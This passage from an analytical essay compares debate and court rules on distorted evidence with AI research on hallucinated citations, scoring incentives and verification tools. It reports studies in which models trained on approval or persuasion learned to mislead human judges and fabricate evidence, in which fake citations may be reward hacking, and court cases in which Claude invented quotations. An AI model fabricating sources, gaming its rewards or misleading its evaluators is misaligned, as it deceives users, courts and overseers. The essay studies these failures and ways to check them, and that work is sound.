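Or suppose B's false quotation merely has "can't" where the court wrote "cannot". The schedule sets the same $1,000 penalty for that as for a missing "not". A researcher who cares about materiality might set the penalty for harmless errors at a quarter of that amount. B's score would then fall to $1,750, putting B ahead again.

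Lagesen chose the amounts to punish lawyers in line with other courts' penalties, and she did not need to measure how badly each kind of error misleads a reader. A researcher who uses them as weights should therefore also publish the number of errors of each kind, so that others can apply different weights. When answers differ in length, the researcher should also divide the score by the number of citations. Otherwise a model could improve its score just by citing less.

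### Whether a model can be at fault

All these judges held people responsible. Howe's errors came from a product sold by a major legal publisher, and the judges told lawyers to check such products as they would any other. Sethi said he didn't know his staff had used AI, and the judges answered that the signature was his.

Developers don't sign court filings, so these rules don't apply to them. They can still be at fault in the ordinary sense, for example by promising more than their products can do. The *Lnu* judges criticized legal AI companies that count only invented material as hallucination. They agreed with Magesh and colleagues that this is "plainly irrational", because a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate by that definition. Lagesen's remark about design also applies to developers. If a company knows that its software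 will produce some false citations, it can foresee that some users will rely on them.

The user's share of the blame depends partly on what she could have checked. A lawyer has the training to check citations and usually has access to the databases. Someone representing herself may have neither, though the Oregon court has sanctioned a self-represented person for relying on AI and search engines. A patient who asks about a drug has not promised anyone that the answer is accurate.

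It is much less clear that a model itself can be at fault. Recklessness and bad faith depend on what someone knew or suspected, and people disagree about whether a language model knows anything in the relevant sense. A fine would also have no effect on the model, because only the developer or the user can pay it. The debate rules are easier to apply to models because a judge can find distortion by comparing two texts, without deciding what anyone had in mind.

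Still, much of the evidence judges use to find fault is conduct, and a model's conduct can be recorded. A log can show whether the model had the source in its context when it misquoted, or whether it opened a file it claimed to have read. Researchers could also tell a model that one of its citations can't be found, and record whether it withdraws the citation, insists that it is real, or offers a similar-sounding case that doesn't support the point, as Sethi did. The test should include some genuine citations, because a model that withdraws every citation when challenged is also unreliable.

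## Why debaters, lawyers and models distort

A debater who finds a sentence that perfectly supports her case has a reason not to read the next one. If the author goes on to qualify the claim, she needs another card, and her opponent may never check. Lawyers face a similar temptation, because a point carries more weight in a higher court's words. The reply brief in *Fletcher v. Experian*, an appeal against a fee order, quoted the Supreme Court as saying that "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices". Elrod listed that quotation, which would have helped the appeal, among the fabrications.

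Debate coaches have long complained about this. In *Evidence and Debate*, Eagan, a high-school coach in Washington State, says that debaters cut cards to fit their case. Some leave out the part of a definition that contradicts them, and others quote a single helpful sentence from an author who was only describing the opposing view.

Eagan's main example, from the 1991–92 season, is a card quoting the director of a national center on homelessness. She told a congressional committee that half of the poor spent over 70% of their income on housing, and that this put some 16 million people at immediate risk of homelessness. Eagan objects that the card doesn't define "poor" and that the director had a cause to promote. Those are good reasons to distrust the director, but a debater who reads her words accurately hasn't distorted them. Debaters can present an exaggerated claim without breaking any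 rule by quoting an author who exaggerated.

### What a distortion is worth

Suppose two debate teams are evenly matched, and an exaggerated paraphrase would raise one team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. If the only penalty for getting caught is losing the round, exaggerating improves that team's odds as long as the chance of getting caught is below about 9%. The risk of disqualification would lower that threshold.

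The NSDA's rules also make accusations risky, because a debater who makes a formal allegation and can't prove it loses the round. A debater with an even chance of winning anyway should accuse only if she is more than 50% sure of proving it. If she is already losing, a lower chance of proving it is enough. Eagan similarly noticed that teams tended to bring up the educational purpose of debate when they felt they were losing.

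For a lawyer, the main gain is often time. The *Fletcher* brief attributed quotations to nine decisions. Suppose that opening and searching each one takes 20 minutes and that an hour of the lawyer's time is worth $300, so checking all nine costs $900. Suppose also that half of unchecked AI-drafted briefs contain a serious error, and that a court penalizes 30% of those. The expected penalty is:

**chance of an error × chance of a penalty if there is an error × cost of the penalty**

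| Situation | Calculation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 0.5 × 0.3 × $3,000 | $450 |
| Fine, suspension and lost clients | 0.5 × 0.3 × $50,000 | $7,500 |
| Fine only, with a more accurate model | 0.1 × 0.3 × $3,000 | $90 |

The $3,000 is the median sum reported earlier for American lawyers, and the other figures are only illustrations. If the fine were the only risk, a lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check unless the fine exceeded $6,000. Suspension and a damaged reputation probably deter lawyers much more than fines do.

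The same fine deters less as models become more accurate, because an unchecked brief is less likely to contain an error. If only 10% of unchecked briefs contained one, the fine would have to exceed $30,000 to make checking worthwhile. Errors that are harder to notice also need larger penalties. If courts caught 60% of fake cases but only 10% of false descriptions of real cases, they would have to fine a false description six times as much as a fake case to deter both equally, whereas the *Ringo* schedule sets the fine at twice as much.

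This arithmetic assumes lawyers know the risk and bear the cost of checking. Unlike a lawyer on a fixed fee, one who bills by the hour can charge the client for that time.

The Fifth Circuit once proposed a rule requiring anyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text. It received thirteen comments, many of which called the rule unnecessary because existing rules already required accuracy. The court dropped the proposal, concluding that existing rules and their penalties would deter misconduct. But in February 2026, Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better" and cited 239 American cases involving lawyers. The certificate might not have prevented this, because a lawyer who signs a brief without checking it may sign a certificate just as carelessly.

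### Tests that reward a guess

Courts cannot fine language models, and developers can train and select models in ways that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in an exam because a blank answer scores zero. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

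Suppose a test asks which decision established a legal rule, and a model has a 20% chance of naming the right one. A guess earns 0.2 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right does better on average than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, a guess is then worth:

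**p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)**

With a threshold of 0.75, the deduction for a wrong answer is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). The 20% guess now has an expected score of 0.2 − (0.8 × 3) = −2.2 points, so the model scores better by answering "I don't know". Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

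OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table show how the models would score under different rules.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Points per 100 questions, no deduction | 22 | 24 |
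| Points per 100 questions, one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

Under the usual scoring, o4-mini is two points ahead, although it gives 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. Deducting a twentieth of a point per error would reverse the ranking.

The scoring argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but not that the tests made any particular model guess. OpenAI's post says evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations matter because developers want high scores and build their models accordingly.

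Training experiments give more direct evidence that rewards affect guessing. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a small model given full reward for admitting uncertainty declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one test, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fewer wrong answers after moderate rewards for answering "I don't know".

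Models would invent some facts even without this incentive. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, but some facts follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to invent at least 20% of birthdays. The page numbers of a little-known paper are a similar kind of fact.

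Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores better than an admission of ignorance. But this incentive explains fabricated sources better than it explains exaggeration, because a test that marks only the final answer gives a model no extra points for overstating what a source says.

### Readers who like citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied which answers people prefer when models can search the web. Visitors to a website asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote for the better one. They cast 12,652 votes in seven weeks. Answers with more citations tended to win (coefficient 0.209, where zero means no relationship).

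The team then used a language model to judge, for about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so voters favored both almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The "irrelevant" group included both pages on related subjects and claims that went slightly beyond the source, which are the errors readers are least likely to notice.

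These are correlations, and voters may have liked something else about the answers with many citations, such as their length, since longer answers also tended to win. Still, voters who opened the links would probably have preferred supporting citations by a wider margin.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomized experiment on 4,927 Americans. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Only some saw reference links. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was as large with broken, invalid or hallucinated links as with valid ones.

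Li and Aral also colored parts of the text to show how confident the AI was. This reduced trust, even when the color showed high confidence. A developer competing for users therefore has a reason to display links without showing how uncertain the AI is.

Models also read citations, for instance when developers use them to grade other models' answers. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated citations or none. On average, adding either kind of citation raised every model's error rate. The researchers interpret this as pressure from authority.

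In their results, however, fabricated citations raised errors on true claims in all seven models, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, they reduced errors in three models, increased them in three and made little difference in one. Simple persuasion doesn't explain this pattern, because a model that trusted citations would accept more true claims as well as more false ones, so its errors on true claims should fall.

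Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini apparently treated any claim more skeptically when it came with a fabricated citation. Some skepticism was reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, but a bad citation doesn't make a true claim false. The prestige of the invented journal made almost no difference. The model that graded the answers couldn't check whether a source existed, so the exact rates are uncertain. The benchmark is good evidence that citations can change a model's judgment, but weaker evidence that they make models accept claims.

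A developer who rewards citations without checking support can teach a model to cite sources that don't support its claims. Suppose the reward is one point for each sentence with a citation, and a model writes ten sentences, six of which its sources support. The model earns six points if it cites sources only for those six, and ten if it adds a citation to every sentence. Training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely, so the model learns to add the four unsupported citations.

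Developers rarely publish enough detail about their rewards to show how often this happens. Abbas and colleagues found that some small models cited sources for nearly everything they wrote from memory. A reward for citing could cause this, but so could training on examples in which nearly every sentence has a citation.

### Training on approval

Many developers train models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers reward the main model for answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a good argument from a bad one that sounds good, the main model may learn to produce either.

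Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In one version of the experiment, training raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points without making the model more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

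The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and carefully selected passages. It had also invented evidence before this training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Training therefore seems to have made the fabrications more convincing, though perhaps not more common.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the stories. The model being trained was like a debater who can learn to sound right but not to be right, because the debater has only the first lines of an article and the judge has none of it.

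When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer main model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and rewards no longer rose while accuracy fell. They tested only one of the three original setups and did not repeat the part with human judges. Their results also don't show that the cuts to the stories caused the problem by themselves. When they cut the stories again while keeping their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy did not return.

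Critics of Wen and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the study measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. Their correction suggests that both the raters and the model need access to the source. A rater who votes on an answer with ten links should therefore open them.

### Training a model to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come much closer to training an advocate. They used records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. One model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the change in that probability after three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for using the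 right format.

When a juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the smallest prosecutor model, Qwen3-4B, raised it by 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterward. The trained model also made more than six fabricated claims per game, up from about one, and misrepresented real evidence more often, although nobody had told it to fabricate anything.

Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly linked to larger changes in the juror's belief, but logical argument worked too. The reward depended only on the juror's belief, so an invented witness could produce the same reward as a good inference.

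Some of the fabrications were probably not lies. In the case of Francis Smith, tried in 1804 for killing Thomas Millwood during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, the prosecutor model wrote that "No one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd", which the evidence didn't establish. When the researchers asked the prosecutor models whether claims like this one were true, the models often accepted them as real evidence, and more often when they were still playing the prosecutor. Further training made the models worse at recognizing a fixed set of fabrications.

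The game left out much of what restrains real advocates. No defense lawyer challenged the evidence, and the prosecutors faced no penalty for inventing it. The prosecutors were small models, and a single larger model served as juror and also counted the fabrications. The study therefore shows what happens when persuasion is nearly all that counts, not how often ordinary assistants distort their sources.

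### Wanting to win

A debater exaggerates because she thinks it will help her win. A model can exaggerate without wanting anything, because its developers rewarded behavior that went with high test scores, approval or persuasion, and that behavior may continue when it is no longer being scored. The models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors also fabricated more when they acted as house sellers and nutritionists, roles they had not trained for. The fabrication looks more like a habit than a calculation about a particular trial, although the new roles also called for persuasion.

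Fines and disqualification depend on people thinking ahead. A debater who learns that the penalty has doubled can be more careful in the next round. A released model can't learn from a fine this way, but developers can build a penalty into training. When Wei and colleagues did this, their models used far fewer misleading strategies. The models still became more persuasive, but by less than models trained without the penalty.

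Wei and colleagues gave their models definitions of the forbidden strategies. This helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued to reward persuasion alone. A debate coach who teaches honesty but praises only wins might see much the same result.

Training the models in the study to recognize fabricated evidence wasn't enough either. They learned to spot it almost perfectly but used misleading strategies about as often as before. An honest debater stops using a card when she discovers it is fake, but the models' reward still depended on the juror, so they gained nothing by acting on what they recognized.

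Comparing a quotation with its source works whatever caused the error. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how public benchmarks are scored, which depends on the developer, rather than the model, wanting to win. Companies compete for high rankings much as debaters compete for trophies. If a wrong citation lost more points than an admission of ignorance, companies would have a reason to train models that admit when they don't know.

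## Checks that can enforce the standards

Misquotations are easiest to prevent while the model is writing, because software can copy the source's words instead of leaving the model to retype them. Once the text is written, a person or program has to compare it with the source to find any errors.

### Copying quotations by position

Developers who use Claude can turn on a feature, described in Anthropic's *Citations*, that takes the typing of quotations away from the model:

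1. Software splits each supplied document into sentences.
2. Claude writes its answer and marks, in a fixed internal format, which sentences support each claim.
3. Software turns each mark into a position in the document and copies out the text found there.

In Anthropic's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When Claude answers that the grass is green, the citation gives character positions 0 and 20 as its start and end, and the software copies those 20 characters from the document. The programmer Simon Willison compares this to "deterministic quoting", an older design by Matt Yeung that developers had to build themselves with fairly complex code.

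The smallest unit is normally a whole sentence, so a citation can't drop a "not" or a "usually" from the middle. In *Precision Specialty Metals*, this would have restored the seven words that the government's lawyer cut from Justice Thomas's sentence, but not the sentence she left out after her *McAllister* quotation. Developers can reduce the risk of such omissions by supplying text in blocks of their own choosing, which the software doesn't split further. If each block is a full paragraph, every citation includes the whole paragraph, much as the NCFCA requires of a debate card.

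The copying protects only the citation. Claude writes the rest of the answer freely and could put invented words inside quotation marks there, so a developer also needs to check that quotations in the answer match the source word for word. Claude may also make a claim without citing anything. Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each item has a value and a citation, because the feature guarantees neither.

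An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* guaranteed "valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer shows that the words are in the document, but the document may be worthless. Judge Castel attached one of ChatGPT's invented opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*. According to the UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis at first loaded the full text of the fake opinion, with links to other fake cases, and later replaced it with an image. A model given the full-text version could have quoted the fake opinion accurately, with a valid pointer to it.

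### A passage for every claim

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to enforce a requirement that models follow every claim with a document's identifier and a verbatim passage from that document.

The simplest method is to ask for faithful quotation in the prompt. Another method, constrained decoding, limits which words the model can choose. A program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a quoted passage. During a quoted passage, the program permits only words that continue the document's text. If a document contains the sentence "The tariff will not reduce imports" and the model has written "The tariff will", the only word it can choose next is "not".

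The remaining method lets the model write freely and then repairs its quotations. If a quotation doesn't match the document, the program replaces it with the most similar passage, provided the overlap is at least 0.7. The overlap is the number of words the two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the model misquotes the tariff sentence as "The tariff will reduce imports". The two versions share five of six words, an overlap of 0.83, so the program puts the "not" back. The reader now sees an accurate quotation that contradicts the claim above it. That is better than a false quotation, but a developer who repairs quotations should then check again that they support the claims.

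The table shows how well two small models picked out the passages marked as evidence in three sets of questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Prompt only | Constrained | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, general questions | 12.80 | 55.11 | 61.87 |
| Qwen3-8B, biomedicine | 6.18 | 17.35 | 24.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, questions from 32 fields | 5.56 | 27.23 | 28.44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, general questions | 12.42 | 29.99 | 41.80 |
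| Gemma-3-12B, biomedicine | 28.84 | 20.76 | 20.90 |
| Gemma-3-12B, questions from 32 fields | 16.01 | 27.34 | 30.13 |

Both methods helped in five of the six rows, but most scores stayed low, even with constrained decoding, which makes misquotation impossible. The models often quoted accurately from the wrong part of the document. They also cited earlier material more often. On the biomedical questions, which came with five documents each, 81.8% of citations went to the first two. Larger models would probably do better, but in the Johns Hopkins study most of Claude Opus 5's claims went beyond what it quoted, even though every quotation was accurate.

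When a model failed to produce a valid citation after three retries, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents. This happened on around 40% of the general questions. Users may find this annoying, but a debater without a card should do the same.

### Rewarding supported citations

Developers can also try to train models to cite well. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research agent whose training included this reward:

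**citation reward = 0.6 × support score + 0.4 × share of citations that lead to a real snippet**

For the support score, a judge model checks whether the snippets cited for each claim are relevant and support it. If a claim has no citation, the judge checks whether it needed one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) combines its scores with the same weights.

The second part of the formula is easy to exploit. Suppose an agent makes ten claims that need sources and attaches a real snippet to each, but none of the snippets supports its claim. The agent's support score is zero, but it still earns 0.4 because all its citations point to real snippets. It would earn nothing if it left the citations out. The reward therefore discourages invented sources but encourages the agent to attach real ones to claims they don't support.

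The judge's instructions can weaken the first part too. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the judge may rate a claim "fully supported" if the snippet supports "most information in the statement". Opus 5's claim about aspirin in pregnancy could pass under that wording, even though the quotation covered only the dose and the purpose, not the starting week. Training a model on such ratings would do little to discourage small unsupported additions.

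Rewarding a model for citations that support its claims doesn't reward it for reading the sources either. In the test by Singha Roy and colleagues, DR Tulu opened only 5 of the 1,082 links it cited. Its citation reward compares claims with stored snippets, so opening a page may have done little to raise that reward.

Some designers anticipate that agents will game the scoring. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes agents that write peer reviews and rebuttals. The designers worried that an agent would search forever to avoid writing the review, so they deducted 1 point for using no search tools, added 1 for keeping the number of searches within a target range, and deducted 0.6 otherwise. This should stop the endless searching, but an agent could learn to run a few pointless searches to reach the range.

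*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses a stricter reward for a narrower task. A small model reads a passage with a citation removed, searches for the missing paper and earns 1 point if it picks the one the author cited, otherwise 0. The designers hide the paper that the passage came from, because its reference list would give the answer away. Fluent writing can't earn the point, but only the author's choice counts as correct, even if another paper supports the passage better. Medical authors cite sources inaccurately for about one claim in six.

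Fabrication may itself be a way of gaming ordinary training. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to 12 versions of openly available models, some with only basic training and others also trained as assistants. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the assistants but not in the basic versions. The gap between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points, or 41.5 when Naboulsi added three more versions.

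Asking for citations also means asking for a longer answer, so Naboulsi included a prompt that asked only for length. The citation request raised fabrication by 28.4 points more than the length request did, or 12.6 points more under the original analysis plan. Naboulsi also trained a scoring model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. The model ranked the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they had more citations.

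This fits the idea that training rewards answers for looking sourced, but Naboulsi calls that explanation possible and unproven. An assistant that simply follows instructions would also produce more citations when asked, including fake ones. The idea also predicted that later training would raise fabrication most on the questions where it is most tempting, but that prediction failed. To settle the matter, researchers would have to train the same model with different citation rewards and compare the results.

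### Reference checkers and their false alarms

Conferences now screen papers for fake references before publishing them. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran an automatic checker in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed fakes, but reported a significant rate of false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measures how often checkers raise false alarms and how often they miss fakes.

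Their benchmark has 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are genuine records from machine-learning conferences and preprints. The rest have errors of 14 kinds. Some errors are easy to find, such as a publication date in the future. Harder ones include a title that differs from a real paper's by a word or two, and a real paper listed under another paper's authors.

To see what the results mean in practice, suppose a conference receives 1,000 references and 20 of them are fake. Using each checker's rates on the main test set, it would get roughly these results:

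| Checker | Fakes caught (of 20) | Genuine references flagged (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 151 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 19 | 468 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 |
| bibtex-updater | 16 | 50 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 |

Every checker in the table would give an editor more false alarms than fake references. Opus 4.7 catches 18 of the 20 fakes, but about eight of every nine references it flags are genuine.

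Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more fake references but also led it to flag more genuine ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although every database lacks some real papers. İlter made a similar mistake in the first audit by treating references that couldn't be resolved as suspect. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and having a person check the other doubtful cases.

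The best result came from combining a conventional program, bibtex-updater, with a language model. The program checks every reference and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. Kim and colleagues wrote bibtex-updater while designing the benchmark, so they treat its scores as an upper limit.

Even that combination would raise mostly false alarms where fakes are rare. İlter's corrected audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. If the combination wrongly flagged 3.7% of genuine references there too, it would raise about 333 false alarms to find those 13, and an editor who trusted the flags would accuse hundreds of honest authors.

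The models' false-alarm rates also change over time. On the same test, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. False alarms also increase when papers are newer than a model's training data. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. A verbatim check avoids both problems because it only compares characters.

The ranking also depends on what counts as a fake. If an editor accepts a citation to a real paper with the wrong details, flags on four of the 14 kinds of error count as false positives, and bibtex-updater alone does better than the combination. None of these tools checks the text of the cited paper, so they can't determine whether it supports the claim.

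### *Brooks v. Lowe's*

A lawyer named Wilkins tried an easier check in *Brooks v. Lowe's Home Centers*, a personal injury case in Louisiana. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) reports that Claude drafted his brief and a human law clerk found invented quotations in it. Wilkins told Claude about the errors and asked it to correct them. He filed the new version without reading it, and it contained more invented material.

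Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*. He praised the lawyer, Wilkins, for his honesty but fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The judge found it hard to understand how Wilkins could rely on Claude alone to fix the quotations when he knew Claude had invented them.

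The clerk had usefully found quotations that weren't real, but telling a model that a quotation is false doesn't give it the true one. Without the text of the opinion, the model can only write another plausible sentence, the same way it wrote the first. Wilkins could have pasted in the opinions, asked Claude to choose replacements from them, and then searched the opinions to confirm that each replacement appeared there. He now plans to have "a human with a law degree" check every citation and quotation before filing.

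Asking other models doesn't solve this either. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the plaintiff's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted his appeal briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. According to the California Court of Appeal (2025), he admitted that he had not read the enhanced briefs before filing them. Mixon, in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, says the other platforms were Claude, Gemini and Grok, and counts 21 fake quotations that reached the court.

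Mixon, the court's managing attorney, writes that the four systems amplified each other's fabrications, but the facts show only that the later three failed to remove them. Those three may have caught other fabrications, and nobody knows whether Mostafavi gave them the cases to compare with the brief. The model Zhang and colleagues used to judge support did well, but it had the quoted text beside each claim. A checker needs the source, whether it is a person or a model.

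### The formal allegation in debate

An opponent has a better reason to look for errors than the writer does, and debate gives her a quick way to act on what she finds. Under the NSDA rules, a formal allegation during a round works like this:

1. The debater states clearly that she is making a formal allegation.
2. She names the violation, which must be distortion, non-existent evidence or clipping.
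3. The judge stops the round and examines the evidence from both sides.
4. If the judge finds a violation, the accused side loses the round and may face disqualification. If not, the accuser loses the round.

Suppose a debater reads a card that says "The tariff will reduce imports". Her opponent asks for the article and sees that the original says "will not reduce". The opponent can allege distortion and put the two texts side by side. If the opponent only suspects that the article's author had doubts about the tariff, that should be raised as an ordinary argument, which the judge will weigh without anyone forfeiting the round.

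Allegations of distortion or non-existent evidence can also be made after the round. A coach, another adult from the school or a judge of the round must notify the tournament's officials within 20 minutes of the last ballots coming in, and the coach then has 10 minutes to put the allegation in writing. If the officials think it has merit, the accused side has 20 minutes to answer with evidence. Here too, the accuser loses the round if the allegation fails. A school can appeal a disqualification to the national office, whose decision is final, and the tournament can hold at most one more round before that decision.

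This risk lets some real violations go unchallenged, because a debater who doubts a card may keep quiet, even though the same doubts would be reason enough for an editor to open the article. The rule suits a contest that has to finish on schedule better than it would suit a hospital, where nobody should be penalized for questioning a citation.

### Opponents in court

A court can deny legal fees to a side that doesn't report its opponent's fabricated citations. The judges in *Noland* ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000 to the court but awarded the other side nothing, although the appeal was frivolous and the other side had asked for its legal fees. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) quotes the judges' explanation that the opposing lawyers "did not alert the court to the fabricated citations" and apparently learned of them only from the court's own order. WSHB's *First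 Published Opinion on AI Fabricated Citations in Legal Briefs* notes that the opposing lawyers had also failed to document their costs, so *Noland* doesn't establish that a lawyer who misses a fake citation will always lose her fees.

Later courts have gone further. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a Minnesota judge who found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked the cases his opponent cited, which did not exist. The judge said lawyers must do a basic check of the cases the other side cites, but did not sanction this lawyer because he had cited no fake cases himself.

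A California dispute over custody of a dog had a harsher result. Leslie Ann Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, had a lawyer who didn't notice and later drafted a proposed order that cited them as real. The trial judge adopted it. On appeal, Torres argued that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases. The appeals court agreed but refused to help him, because his own lawyer had put the cases in the order.

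Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own filings are accurate for missing fakes in an opponent's. He has a point, since the cost of checking falls on a client who did nothing wrong. Refusing to award that client attorney's fees is easier to defend than a fine, because the fees are meant to cover work the fakes caused, and a lawyer who never noticed them did less of that work.

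Some opponents check more than they have to. In *Brooks*, Lowe's reviewed other filings by the same firm and asked the judge to investigate all its lawyers for an "unchecked habit of misstating law", according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing ‘Systemic Issues’* (2026). A judge who sees one brief at a time would have trouble finding such a pattern.

Opponents are a less useful check if they rely on the same shortcuts. AFP reports that a federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of one case for filing AI-assisted briefs that cited nonexistent cases. She fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her district for two years.

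### Two models before a judge

Researchers have tried giving AI systems an opponent too. In experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, two models argued for opposing answers to a question about a story. The judge, a person or a weaker model, couldn't read the story, but a program marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in it. A debater could still choose a misleading passage, but the judge could see when a quotation was invented.

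*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes this experiment and two similar ones. Judges were more accurate when they heard a debate than when they heard a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In one of the studies, many of the mistakes people made with a single human adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage, as the rule of completeness allows in court.

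The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot a question also hears from one adviser, but a good chatbot is wrong much less than half the time, so a second debater would have fewer errors to correct.

Results also depend on how the debate works. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that in early experiments, one- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A later study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), found an improvement and attributes the difference partly to longer debates, which ended only when the judge chose.

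The same paper found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate. When Wei and colleagues trained prosecutor models to persuade a juror, the models fabricated more evidence. The tasks differed in many ways, but the results may have differed partly because the prosecutors had no opponent.

More recent research has moved away from hidden texts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and tests whether a critic's arguments help the judge give better rewards in training. This could be useful to developers, but it doesn't test whether debate exposes misleading quotations. A good experiment would keep the hidden text and the marked quotations, and count how often a model supplies the sentence that its opponent left out.

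### Court rules on verification

Judges can also require lawyers to certify whether they used generative AI. The Fifth Circuit considered and dropped such a requirement, which would have missed people who copied AI errors from another source. If William Ghiorso's explanation was true and his staff had copied the fake citations from a web page, his office might have certified in good faith that it had used no generative AI.

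Promises have also failed in practice. Elrod notes in *Fletcher* that a magistrate judge found Heather Hersh reckless in an earlier case, in June 2025, but imposed no fine because he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candor. Hersh swore to that court that her firm had taken steps to reinforce both. A few months later she signed the brief with 16 fabricated quotations.

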